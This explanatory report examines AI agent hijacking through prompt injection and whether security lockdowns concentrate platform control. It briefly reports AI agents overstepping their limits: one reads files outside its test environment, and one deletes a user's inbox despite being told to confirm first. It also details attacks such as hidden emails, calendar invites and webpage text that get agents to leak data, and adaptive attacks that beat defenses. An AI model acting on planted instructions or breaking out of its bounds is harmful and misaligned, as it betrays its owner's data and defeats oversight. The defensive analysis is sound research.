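# How security lockdowns for AI agents could concentrate control over general-purpose computing

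## General-purpose computers, AI agents and the idea of a lockdown

A general-purpose computer, such as a personal computer (PC), can run any program its owner chooses. In *The Generative Internet*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2006) traced the PC's openness to the separation of hardware from software. A pocket calculator comes with its instructions built in, whereas a PC can keep taking new ones from the manufacturer, the user or a third party. He called technologies like the PC "generative" because large, uncoordinated groups of people can use them to make things the designers never planned. A generative technology need not be open source. Microsoft kept the inner workings of Windows secret, but anyone could write a program for it and any owner could install that program without Microsoft's permission. An information appliance, by contrast, runs only the programs its maker or seller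 has designated. The TiVo video recorder, for example, was a PC running Linux but was almost entirely closed to outside software.

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out a task with tools such as a browser, files or email. The model chooses an action, reads the result and uses it to decide what to do next until the task is finished. To do this it needs the owner's accounts and passwords, which makes it a valuable target. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly had warned about OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves. If an owner left its web interface misconfigured and open to the internet, outsiders could read every credential the agent used, along with months of private messages and attachments. They could also message the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and the traffic would look normal.

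Agent hijacking means making someone else's agent serve an attacker's ends. Attackers can do this without a break-in, mainly through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that the agent will read. Steve Newman described an everyday case in Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* (2025). Researchers posted a Reddit comment in white text on a white background, invisible to a person, then asked Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, to summarize the page. Comet passed the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. The model followed the hidden instructions, generated a temporary password for the simulated victim's Perplexity account and shared it with the attacker.

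AT&T's long-distance network had a similar weakness in the early 1970s. As Zittrain recounts, it used a 2600-hertz tone as a control signal on the same line that carried the conversation. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone, and callers used it to dial for free. AT&T fixed the problem by moving control signals off the voice line. A language model has no separate channel for instructions, so the owner's request and the attacker's comment both reach it as text, and the model has to determine which to follow.

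### The concern as a chain of three claims

The worry about lockdowns starts from the claim that AI models cannot reliably resist hijacking. If that is true, companies will enforce limits in the layers beneath the model, such as the operating system, the device and the cloud, where the limits hold whatever the model does. A few companies own those layers, so their security measures would also give them some control over what everyone else is allowed to run.

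Each claim needs its own test, because the argument fails if any one of them is false. The claim about models depends on measured rates of hijacking and on what rate is tolerable for an agent that can spend money or send email.

Enforcement is already moving down into the operating system. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, from November 2026, describes boundaries that Windows enforces independently of the agent. But where a boundary is enforced does not determine who writes its rules. In principle, a computer's owner could set them as easily as Microsoft could.

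A protective layer can exist without a single owner. Nottingham (2026), in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, gives the example of the web browser, which stands between users and millions of sites and gives each site only limited access to the computer. Several companies make browsers, and they negotiate the trade-offs in open standards bodies. On iOS and Android, by contrast, the company that controls each system makes all the decisions opaquely. Nottingham also doubts that technical boundaries are enough, because if every agent can ask for intrusive permissions, users will grant them out of fatigue.

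### Four lockdown measures

A lockdown measure restricts what may run, connect, hold data or act, and is enforced outside the AI model. Four kinds are most relevant to this report.

Verified software is currently the most visible form of lockdown. Under developer verification, software installs normally only if its maker has registered an identity with the platform provider, the company that controls the layer in question. Google's version for Android took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on September 30, 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). It goes global in January 2027 (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*).

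Remote attestation gives another party cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a device is running. Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* describes the standard model, in which the device produces signed evidence about itself, a verifier checks it, and a relying party (an app or service) decides whether to deal with the device. The technique was at the center of the "trusted computing" dispute of the 2000s.

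With cloud-only data, the provider keeps the data on its own servers, and people can reach it only through the provider's interfaces, with no lasting copy on their devices. Approval of agents is the newest of the four. In Microsoft's scheme for workplaces, an administrator lists unwanted apps, and a device with a listed agent installed can lose access to protected company resources even while the agent is idle.

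| Measure | Who decides | What it blocks | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software | The operating-system maker | Normal installation of apps from unregistered makers | On Android, the owner, after a one-day wait |
| Remote attestation | The relying party | Access to a service from devices that fail its check | The relying party |
| Cloud-only data | The cloud provider | Lasting local copies, and access outside the provider's interfaces | The provider |
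| Approval of agents | On work devices, the employer's administrator | Company resources on devices with an unwanted app; agent actions beyond set limits | The administrator, not the employee |

The person holding the device has an override only in the top row. An employer usually owns the work computer and has ordinary reasons to set its rules, so the bottom row is less troubling than it seems. The issue would be different if the company that sold the computer had the same tool.

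### Defaults, costly overrides and rules without exceptions

Much of the dispute over these measures is about how hard they are to override. A plain default is easy to change. Windows XP warned users before they ran a program from an unknown publisher, but they could dismiss the warning with one click. Zittrain thought such warnings did little good, because someone who opens an infected attachment will also click past a warning. He still recognized that defaults matter, because a software maker that chose not to seek Microsoft's approval would lose every customer who kept the standard settings.

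Android now blocks apps from unregistered developers by default, but a phone's owner can override the block through a deliberately slow process that Google calls the advanced flow. Google's *Android developer verification* lists the steps. The owner turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and reauthenticates, waits a day, and then confirms the change with a fingerprint or face scan. The restart cuts off a scammer who is on a call with the owner or watching the screen, and the delay removes the urgency that such scams depend on. If the owner later switches the flow off, updates to apps from unregistered developers fail until they switch it on again, according to Android Authority. Apps installed from a computer through ADB, a developers' tool, remain exempt.

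Some computers enforce rules that their owners cannot override. Hackaday's *What Happened To Running What You Wanted On Your Own Machine?* describes game consoles as the early model, because their lockout chips let manufacturers charge developers for access. It says the iPhone's App Store then brought that model to a pocket computer.

A hijacked agent that controls the screen may be able to click through a plain warning for the attacker, but it cannot supply its owner's fingerprint. This is a good security reason to choose a design that makes overrides harder, but it does not justify denying the owner an override altogether.

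### Zittrain's prediction and Doctorow's warning

The fear that security problems will lead to locked-down computers is two decades old. Zittrain wrote about it after several years of worms, malicious programs that copy themselves between machines. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected 90% of one kind of Microsoft server within fifteen minutes, and in 2004 Sasser infected more than half a million computers in three days. He blamed openness more than Microsoft, because a user who can install anything can also install something malicious. He expected consumers to tire of malicious software and turn to closed appliances, or to PCs that worked like appliances. He also expected them to undervalue what they gave up, since few buyers value programs that nobody has written yet.

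He predicted that operating-system makers would start with warnings, move on to advising which programs should run, and end up as gatekeepers over every machine on default settings. This would create a "license to code", which would at first require only a verifiable identity behind each piece of software. A government could later demand that the operating-system maker revoke the license. Android's developer verification closely matches the first part of that description.

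Zittrain proposed changing the PC to have a "safe" mode and an "experimental" mode. He also wanted the law to hold companies more responsible for failures the more they controlled what ran. By 2008, in *The Future of the Internet*, he was writing of a mass demand for "lockdown", and in *The End of the Generative Internet* (2009) he called the era of open PCs an anomaly. The Laboratorium's *Dr. Generative* (2010) introduced a review by James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm, who were not convinced that the iPhone signalled a closed future.

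The record since then is mixed. Buyers adopted a closed phone, and Apple sold its curated store partly on safety, as he would have expected. But they kept using open PCs. According to Hackaday, Microsoft sold two versions of Windows locked to software it had signed, Windows RT and Windows 10 S, and both found few buyers. Too much professional and industrial work depends on installing whatever the job needs. Insecurity seems to make a closed device easier to sell when it is a new kind of device, but much less so when it would replace an open one that people already rely on.

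The writer and activist Cory Doctorow started from copyright in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011). He argued that lawmakers can ban hands-free phones from cars and still have cars, but nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Computers are like wheels, he said, because nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except those a legislator or record company dislikes. Companies that try instead build a complete computer with extra software that hides processes from the owner and blocks installations, which Doctorow called spyware. He wanted owners to be able to inspect their devices, set policy on them and terminate any process. Doctorow titled a shorter written version "Lockdown" (Beckedahl, *We haven’t lost yet, but we have to win the copyright war*).

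Only part of Doctorow's argument applies to AI agents. He could predict that bans would fail because the adversary in the copyright disputes was the owner. People wanted to copy music, so they looked for ways around the locks and shared what they found. When an agent is hijacked, the adversary is an outsider, and most owners would welcome a lock that worked. Doctorow's concern about who sets the policy is therefore a better guide here than his prediction of failure. A boundary that owners configure themselves can restrict an agent as tightly as an appliance would, and they can still change it.

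### Are agents in their Windows 95 era?

Newman compares today's agents with Windows 95, which let nearly any program do anything to any data on the machine so that it would stay compatible with software going back to the early 1980s. Closing off access would have broken thousands of programs, so Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked one technique at a time while virus writers found others. When antivirus programs began checking for files that had grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused gaps inside existing files. By one estimate, it infected sixty million computers. Microsoft never repaired Windows 95 but moved its users, over many years, to the separately designed Windows NT line, which became mainstream with Windows XP in the 2000s.

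Newman concludes that AI agents are in a worse position than operating systems were in 1995. Secure operating-system design was already a mature science then, and the task was to migrate to it. He writes that nobody knows how to do the equivalent for AI, even in principle.

The history of Windows, though, is a precedent against lockdowns, because Windows became much more secure while remaining a general-purpose system. Microsoft made it safer with a new architecture and decades of further security work, without requiring programs to be on an approved list. Desktop Windows still runs nearly any executable that its owner opens.

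The newer Windows architecture did not solve the security problem quickly, as the Slammer and Sasser worms both struck after the Windows 95 era. The boundaries it introduced between programs are also still fairly weak. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, observes that modern desktop systems were not really designed to keep programs strongly separated, and that people routinely let coding agents run commands without asking permission. An agent with its owner's full access can do harm without exploiting a flaw in the operating system.

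Newman's pessimism is mainly about the model, however, and containment is another possible fix. It means running the agent inside a boundary that limits its files, network access and actions regardless of the model's output. This would be the closest counterpart to the move to Windows NT. The boundary is ordinary software, which engineers understand far better than language models. Newman notes promising work on secure agent designs, but cautions that they either seriously restrict what an agent can do or make attacks harder without ruling them out. The case for or against stronger lockdowns therefore depends in large part on how useful a contained agent remains.

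### Three questions for every measure

One test of a security measure is whether it stops a legitimate agent that someone has hijacked. Many measures address a different problem, usually malicious software from an unknown source. Comet came from a known company and did its damage with functions its makers had built, so checking the developer's identity would not have stopped it.

A rule aimed at malware can also block a hobbyist's app, a modified phone or a rival company's agent. Those losses count against the rule even when it works, and they count for more when it does little against hijacking.

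Two security measures can block the same action but distribute power very differently, depending on whether the owner, an employer or a platform provider can lift the block, and how difficult or expensive it is to do so.

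## How AI agents are hijacked and how well models resist

### One email, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, illustrates prompt injection with an assistant that can read and send its user's email. The attacker sends the user an ordinary-looking message containing text that a human reader will not see. This text has no effect when the message arrives, but it contains an instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address.

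Later the user asks the assistant to summarize the inbox. The software around the model fetches the new messages and adds them to the model's input along with the user's request. If the hidden text influences the model, its next action is a command to find the internal messages and forward them. The software runs the command under the user's login, so the mail server receives a valid request from an authorized account. The model then goes back to the summary, and the user may notice nothing.

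The attacker never stole a password or installed a program. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, by a browser-security specialist at Microsoft, uses the older term "confused deputy" for an agent in this position, which has real authority and has been tricked into using it by someone who has none. The attacker does not have to pick a victim. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions.

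### Why the model cannot simply ignore instructions in data

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input. Willison explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a language model has no such separation, because its whole input is a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of text.

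Developers can label the parts of that sequence and train the model to give less weight to text from outside. But the labels are also input, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned, so an attacker can look for wording that overcomes that tendency. Attackers often make the planted text resemble a message from the system's operator.

Ordinary computers have had a similar problem. They keep programs and data in the same memory, which for years let attackers smuggle in code disguised as data. Processors then gained a feature that marks areas of memory as data and prevents code in them from running. text/plain leaves open whether a language model could have an equivalent.

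A strict separation would also make agents less useful, because people often want an agent to act on instructions in what it reads. A user might ask it to follow the setup guide on a web page, or to do what a colleague requests in an email. The model then has to use meaning and context to work out which instructions the user would endorse, whereas a processor only has to check a mark on a block of memory.

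### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A single email tool can supply all three. Data can also leave by much less obvious routes than email. A request to load an image from the attacker's server can carry stolen text, and so can a link that the user clicks.

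By June 2025 he had collected dozens of examples, going back to April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. These fixes leave the model as easy to fool as before, and they depend on one vendor controlling the whole product. Many people now combine tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI models. They can assemble the trifecta without realizing it, and no single vendor can block the route by which their data could leave.

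Removing one of the three elements is effective but makes the agent less useful. text/plain gives the example of an agent asked to book a restaurant, order flowers and email a reminder to the user's wife, which needs personal data, access to the open web and the ability to send messages. Companies also fear that a less cautious rival will win the market with a more capable agent.

The trifecta covers only the risk of data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete files or operate any devices its owner has connected to it.

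### The attacks on Gemini and Comet

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. The researchers planted instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, then asked the assistant an everyday question about the user's messages or meetings. Depending on the attack, the assistant deleted calendar events, leaked emails, or opened the windows and switched on the boiler in the user's apartment. Some attacks reached other apps on the device, starting a Zoom video stream of the user or using the web browser to find the user's location.

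The researchers rated the danger with a method adapted from car security. They scored each threat's impact by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they averaged six scores, including ones for the equipment, expertise and time an attacker would need. By this measure, 73% of the threats were high to critical. The figure depends on the researchers' own scoring, and "likelihood" here means how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts it. The study does establish that attacks on a widely used commercial product took no special hardware or inside access.

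Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. It added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that mitigations could lower the risk to between very low and medium. The confirmations and link handling work even when the model follows injected instructions, because they limit what its output can do.

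The attack on Perplexity's Comet browser also shows why it is hard to protect agents by restricting which websites they visit. A hidden Reddit comment led the agent to share a temporary password, and the researchers behind the attack warned that the same technique could send the agent to the user's bank or extract saved passwords, according to Second Thoughts. Microsoft's SmartScreen service already blocks known phishing and malware sites, but text/plain says its developers would be unlikely to recognize a page built for prompt injection. A list of trusted sites would not work either, because such sites, which would probably include Reddit, are full of comments, advertisements and other text by strangers.

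### When attackers adapt to the defense

Researchers have proposed many ways to make models resist hijacking, and most did very well in their inventors' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 of these defenses. They argued that the original tests were too weak because those tests used fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated methods not adapted to the defense. A real attacker would study the defense and revise the attack after each failure.

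They therefore built automated attackers that repeatedly propose a text, score the result and use the score to improve the next one. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the 12 defenses. Against the adaptive attackers, it was above 90% for most of them.

Two of the defenses changed only the prompt. One marked the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted content to keep the model from losing track of it. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. The successful texts it found often presented the harmful action as a step needed to complete the user's task, so reminding the model of that task did not help.

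Instructions in a prompt can fail even without an attacker. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Training the model on examples of attacks did no better. Against one such defense, MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%. Adaptive attacks also got past separate filters that scan text for injections, succeeding more than 90% of the time against three of the four tested and 71% against the other. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless mail.

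The MELON defense runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent tries the same action both times, the instruction must have come from the content it read. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defense worked. When the attacker had full knowledge of it, the rate rose to 95%, because the attacker could write instructions that applied only on the first run.

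On a selected group of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

The test conditions favored the attacker. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, and the automated search could see a filter's confidence score after each try. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets no feedback, although they could rehearse on their own copy of the same product. Some of the 12 defenses target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output, so those results bear less directly on hijacking. The 12 failures show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety, though they do not prove that every defense must fail.

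### Results for the models of 2026

The same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks appears in the September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1. That model's successor came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The fixed attacks came from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in hijacking AI agents. Working with British and American government institutes and model developers, it selected 1,804 contest entries that had worked across several models and arranged them into 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 with one attempt 0.1% of the time and with fifteen attempts 1.0% of the time. The most resistant model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time with fifteen attempts. For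 most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protections against injection, so the comparison probably does not overstate their resistance.

Anthropic, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, warns that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in parentheses, the number of scenarios with at least one success. The safeguards include probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For the browsing test, they also included a classifier that can block a dangerous action.

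| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Controlling a screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing, attacks developed on an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

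Fifteen contest attacks succeeded against the model 1% of the time, while the stronger attacker succeeded in more than half of all its attempts. The test again favored the attacker, which had trained on the same scenarios. Real attackers rarely know the exact setup of their target, and 200 attempts might well attract attention.

The coding results also include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system passes requests to it when a classifier detects a possible cyberattack. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test, and every successful attack went through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a hijacking.

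That impressive number may mean that the newer model resists very well, or that the classifier diverted the most potent attacks before they reached it. In either case, the user gets whichever model answers. A safeguard against the use of AI for hacking seems to have left coding agents more exposed to hijacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

A more powerful model does not automatically resist hijacking better, either. In the stronger coding test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 when it reasoned before answering, and in 91% against Claude Opus 5.

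### Why a low rate can still matter

Willison dismisses products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. The reason is that an attacker can keep trying. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

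With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If a better model reduces *p* to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. An attacker can therefore offset a tenfold improvement in the model by sending ten times as many messages, which is very cheap by email.

The coding results show that real attempts are not independent. With an independent 9.26% chance of success on each of the 200 attempts per scenario, the earlier version of Shade would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in 31. Its attacks worked repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others, so the formula overstated the attacker's chance of succeeding in any particular scenario.

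Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on each new attempt, so *p* rises. Victims are also linked, because millions of people may use the same model, and a message that fools one person's agent is likely to fool many others. At *p* = 1%, a thousand emails yield ten victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But with a shared model, that average could come from many campaigns that catch nobody and an occasional one that catches hundreds. Rare, large attacks are worse for a company that has to respond, since most of the damage may occur before anyone notices.

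### Attacks outside the laboratory

For a long time the evidence consisted almost entirely of demonstrations. In 2025, Steve Newman knew of no real attacks beyond some research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A senior security manager at Google described real-world injections that year as "exceedingly rare". Newman wrote in Second Thoughts that he was not surprised, because few people used agents yet and attacking them offered little profit. Personal computers had also been on sale for 10 to 15 years before viruses became a serious problem.

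Cline, an AI coding tool, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports filed on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by filing a report, and the system did not properly check whether the report's title was hostile. On January 28, 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a particular software package. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get the malicious package into an official Cline update. As a result, OpenClaw was installed with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Krebs on Security reported this account, citing the security firm grith.ai.

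Prompt injection was only the first step in this attack. Ordinary flaws in Cline's release process let the attack spread from one hijacked agent to thousands of machines, and better separation between the agent and that process could have stopped it even after the agent was hijacked. The victims had not been careless, since they had installed an official update from a developer they knew. Criminals have also reached OpenClaw users more simply, through malicious add-ons.

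One serious case is enough to show that the threat is real, but not to estimate how often attacks happen. A shortage of reports would not prove that attacks are rare, because a victim may never connect a leaked document with an email that an assistant summarized weeks earlier.

### The surge in recorded software flaws

Ordinary software flaws are a second source of pressure for tighter control. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

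That share is only partly reassuring. If it holds for this year's flaws, it amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws, twice as many as before, because the total has doubled. However, defenders found many of the newly listed flaws first, and a maker can repair a software flaw with an update. No one can yet repair a model's susceptibility to injection that way.

Attackers may not need new flaws. Amazon described a Russian-speaking hacker, apparently with little skill, who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. According to Krebs on Security, the AI helped find exposed management ports and accounts with weak passwords. When a target had stronger defenses, the hacker moved on. Better passwords and timely software updates would defend against that kind of attack without limiting which programs people may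 run.

The surge matters for agents mainly because any boundary around an agent is software. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Fable 5.1 exploited a weakness in its test environment and read files outside it. The company rated the incident low in severity. Still, a boundary with many unrepaired flaws would protect less than its design suggests, and platform providers can cite this when they argue for faster, compulsory updates.

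### How far the claim about models holds

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison 2025). If this means that no model can resist every attack, it is still true at the end of 2026. Every model in the September tests failed against at least one attacker, and the stronger version of Shade found a successful attack in nearly every coding scenario.

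The best models now defeat nearly all the attacks that human contestants had devised for other models, and in the browsing test the full set of safeguards stopped every attack. That test covered 1,100 attempts, so its result is still consistent with a true attack success rate as high as about 0.3%. The attacks were also developed on an older model, and nobody had optimized them against the safeguards.

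Whether such a rate is good enough depends on what the agent can do. It could be reasonable for an agent that summarizes web pages and cannot send anything. But if a million people used an agent that can move money, a single message sent to all of them would produce about a thousand victims at a rate of 0.1%. Limits outside the model are therefore well justified for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. For example, a rule that an agent may not email a new address without approval would stop the mailbox attack even if the model followed the attacker's instructions.

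## Containing an agent under rules its user sets

A rule against emailing new addresses only helps if a hijacked agent cannot ignore or remove it. If the rule is a sentence in the model's prompt, the model may follow the attacker's text instead. If it is a setting in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can remove it with one command. Microsoft warns that any control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed".

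Security engineers try to keep the parts of a system that every protection depends on small and predictable. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that a language model is a poor choice for such a part because the same prompt can produce different outputs and nobody can prove that the model will always enforce a policy. They compare using one to building memory protection on a processor feature that only probably works. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise advises companies to use controls that still hold when an agent is mistaken or manipulated.

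Owners can set these limits themselves, without an outside gatekeeper. Existing designs differ mainly in how much they can detect about what the agent is doing.

### A sandbox with a declared policy

A sandbox restricts a program to the resources on a list. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) provides sandboxes for agents on Windows. *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* (Claessens, 2026) reports that Microsoft previewed MXC in June 2026 and that a stable version was available by October 9. A developer or an administrator writes a policy listing the files and network destinations the agent needs, and MXC chooses a suitable container to enforce it. The agent doesn't control the policy, so neither it nor any code it writes can add to the list.

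Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may read and change the site's source code and use the tools that build and test it. It may also read the live server's configuration to learn how the site runs, but may not change it. If the model issues a command to change the configuration as a shortcut, the command runs inside the container, where the policy permits only reading that file, so the write fails. It would also fail if an attacker's text had prompted the command.

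Containers vary in strength. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a light form, process isolation, which GitHub's command-line coding agent uses. It limits the files and network addresses that a process can reach. Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account and separates its desktop, clipboard and input devices from the user's, which makes it harder for the agent to fake a window or type into one of the user's. For riskier work, Microsoft planned to add very small virtual machines, which are simulated computers that the hardware helps separate from the real one. The company cited research showing that models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

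A sandbox of this kind does not necessarily stop the mailbox attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email to make an assistant forward a month of internal messages to an outsider. The assistant needs the mail server, so the policy has to allow it. The forwarding command goes to that same server, so a policy that lists only files and destinations would not block it. The sandbox would still stop the assistant from opening the user's tax records or sending data straight to the attacker's machine.

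The owner could stop the attack itself by giving the agent a folder of copied messages and no connection to the mail server. The agent could still summarize the inbox, but not reply to anyone or accept an invitation. Sandboxes therefore suit coding agents, which work mostly on files, better than assistants that work through online accounts.

MXC also gives users less control than it might seem. People who build or configure their own agent can write the policy themselves, but someone who installs a finished agent depends on its developer to offer the right settings. At work, the employer can set those settings centrally.

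### Plain-English rules around a virtual machine

IronCurtain, an open-source prototype by the security researcher Niels Provos, lets the user write the rules for an AI agent in ordinary English. According to Kaspersky's *Why AI agents need an iron curtain*, the agent runs in an isolated virtual machine, away from the user's system and accounts. An AI model turns the user's rules into a formal policy, and the system checks every request the agent makes to an email, messaging or file service against that policy. In ambiguous cases, it is meant to ask the user and update the rules based on the answer.

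A user might write, "You may read all my mail, but ask me before you send anything outside the company." When the hijacked assistant tries to forward the internal messages, the policy check detects that the recipient is outside the company, holds the message, and asks the user whether to send it. A user who wanted only a summary has an obvious reason to refuse.

This rule blocks little useful work, since the agent can still reply to colleagues. But it covers only what the user thought of. It would not stop the agent from following an attacker's instruction to delete the inbox, or to send the messages to a colleague whose account the attacker already controls.

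IronCurtain can apply this rule because it checks messages, which have a recipient, whereas a sandbox can check only the connection to a server. Choosing the right level for rules is harder with agents that operate a screen. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to write security rules about clicks and keystrokes. They describe a research system, ceLLMate, that instead enforces rules on the requests the browser sends to a website. These requests show what the agent is doing, such as posting a comment, whichever buttons it pressed. But ceLLMate depends on information from the website's developers, so the user cannot set up this kind of boundary entirely alone.

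Kaspersky lists several weaknesses in IronCurtain. Running a separate virtual machine for every agent takes a lot of computing power, installation requires engineering skill, and nobody has shown how well the system works in practice. It is also uncertain how accurately an AI model can turn English into a formal policy. If the model took "the company" to include outside contractors, the policy would set the wrong boundary and the user might not notice.

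Kaspersky also doubts that the design can stop prompt injection, because models still cannot separate data from instructions. This objection is weaker, because IronCurtain does not need the agent's model to resist the attack. It only needs a policy that covers the harmful action. The initial policy comes from the user's own words, so a malicious email that arrives later cannot influence how it is written.

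### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further by controlling how information moves through the agent. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal for an assistant with two models. A model without tools reads untrusted content so that the planning model, which has access to the tools, never sees it.

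*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in Willison's own proposal. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model correctly arranges to read the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the reading model has to extract the address, and hidden text in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

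CaMeL closes this gap in four steps:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. Whenever untrusted text needs reading, it passes the text to the reading model and stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. An address extracted from the notes inherits the label of the notes.
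4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies it.

In Bob's case, the policy could allow the message if the address were already on the user's trusted list, and otherwise ask the user.

CaMeL stops the mailbox attack earlier than IronCurtain does. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the planning model writes a program that fetches the messages, has the reading model summarize them, and displays the result. No step sends anything. The hidden instruction reaches only the reading model, which has no tools, and the user never has to answer an approval prompt. The attacker could still corrupt the summary, perhaps by inserting a false warning with a phone number to call.

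The user can no longer delegate open-ended requests. If someone tells the assistant to do whatever a colleague asks in her latest email, the planning model cannot write the steps, because it is not allowed to read the email.

The design can also protect the user's privacy. Reading the mail is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that hosts the planning model would then see the user's request but none of the mail.

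### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defenses, contains 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, along with planted attacks. In the original evaluation, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later tests have confirmed the security but found a much larger drop in the number of tasks completed.

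In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs of ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the checks off. The rules were too strict for many tasks to be possible.

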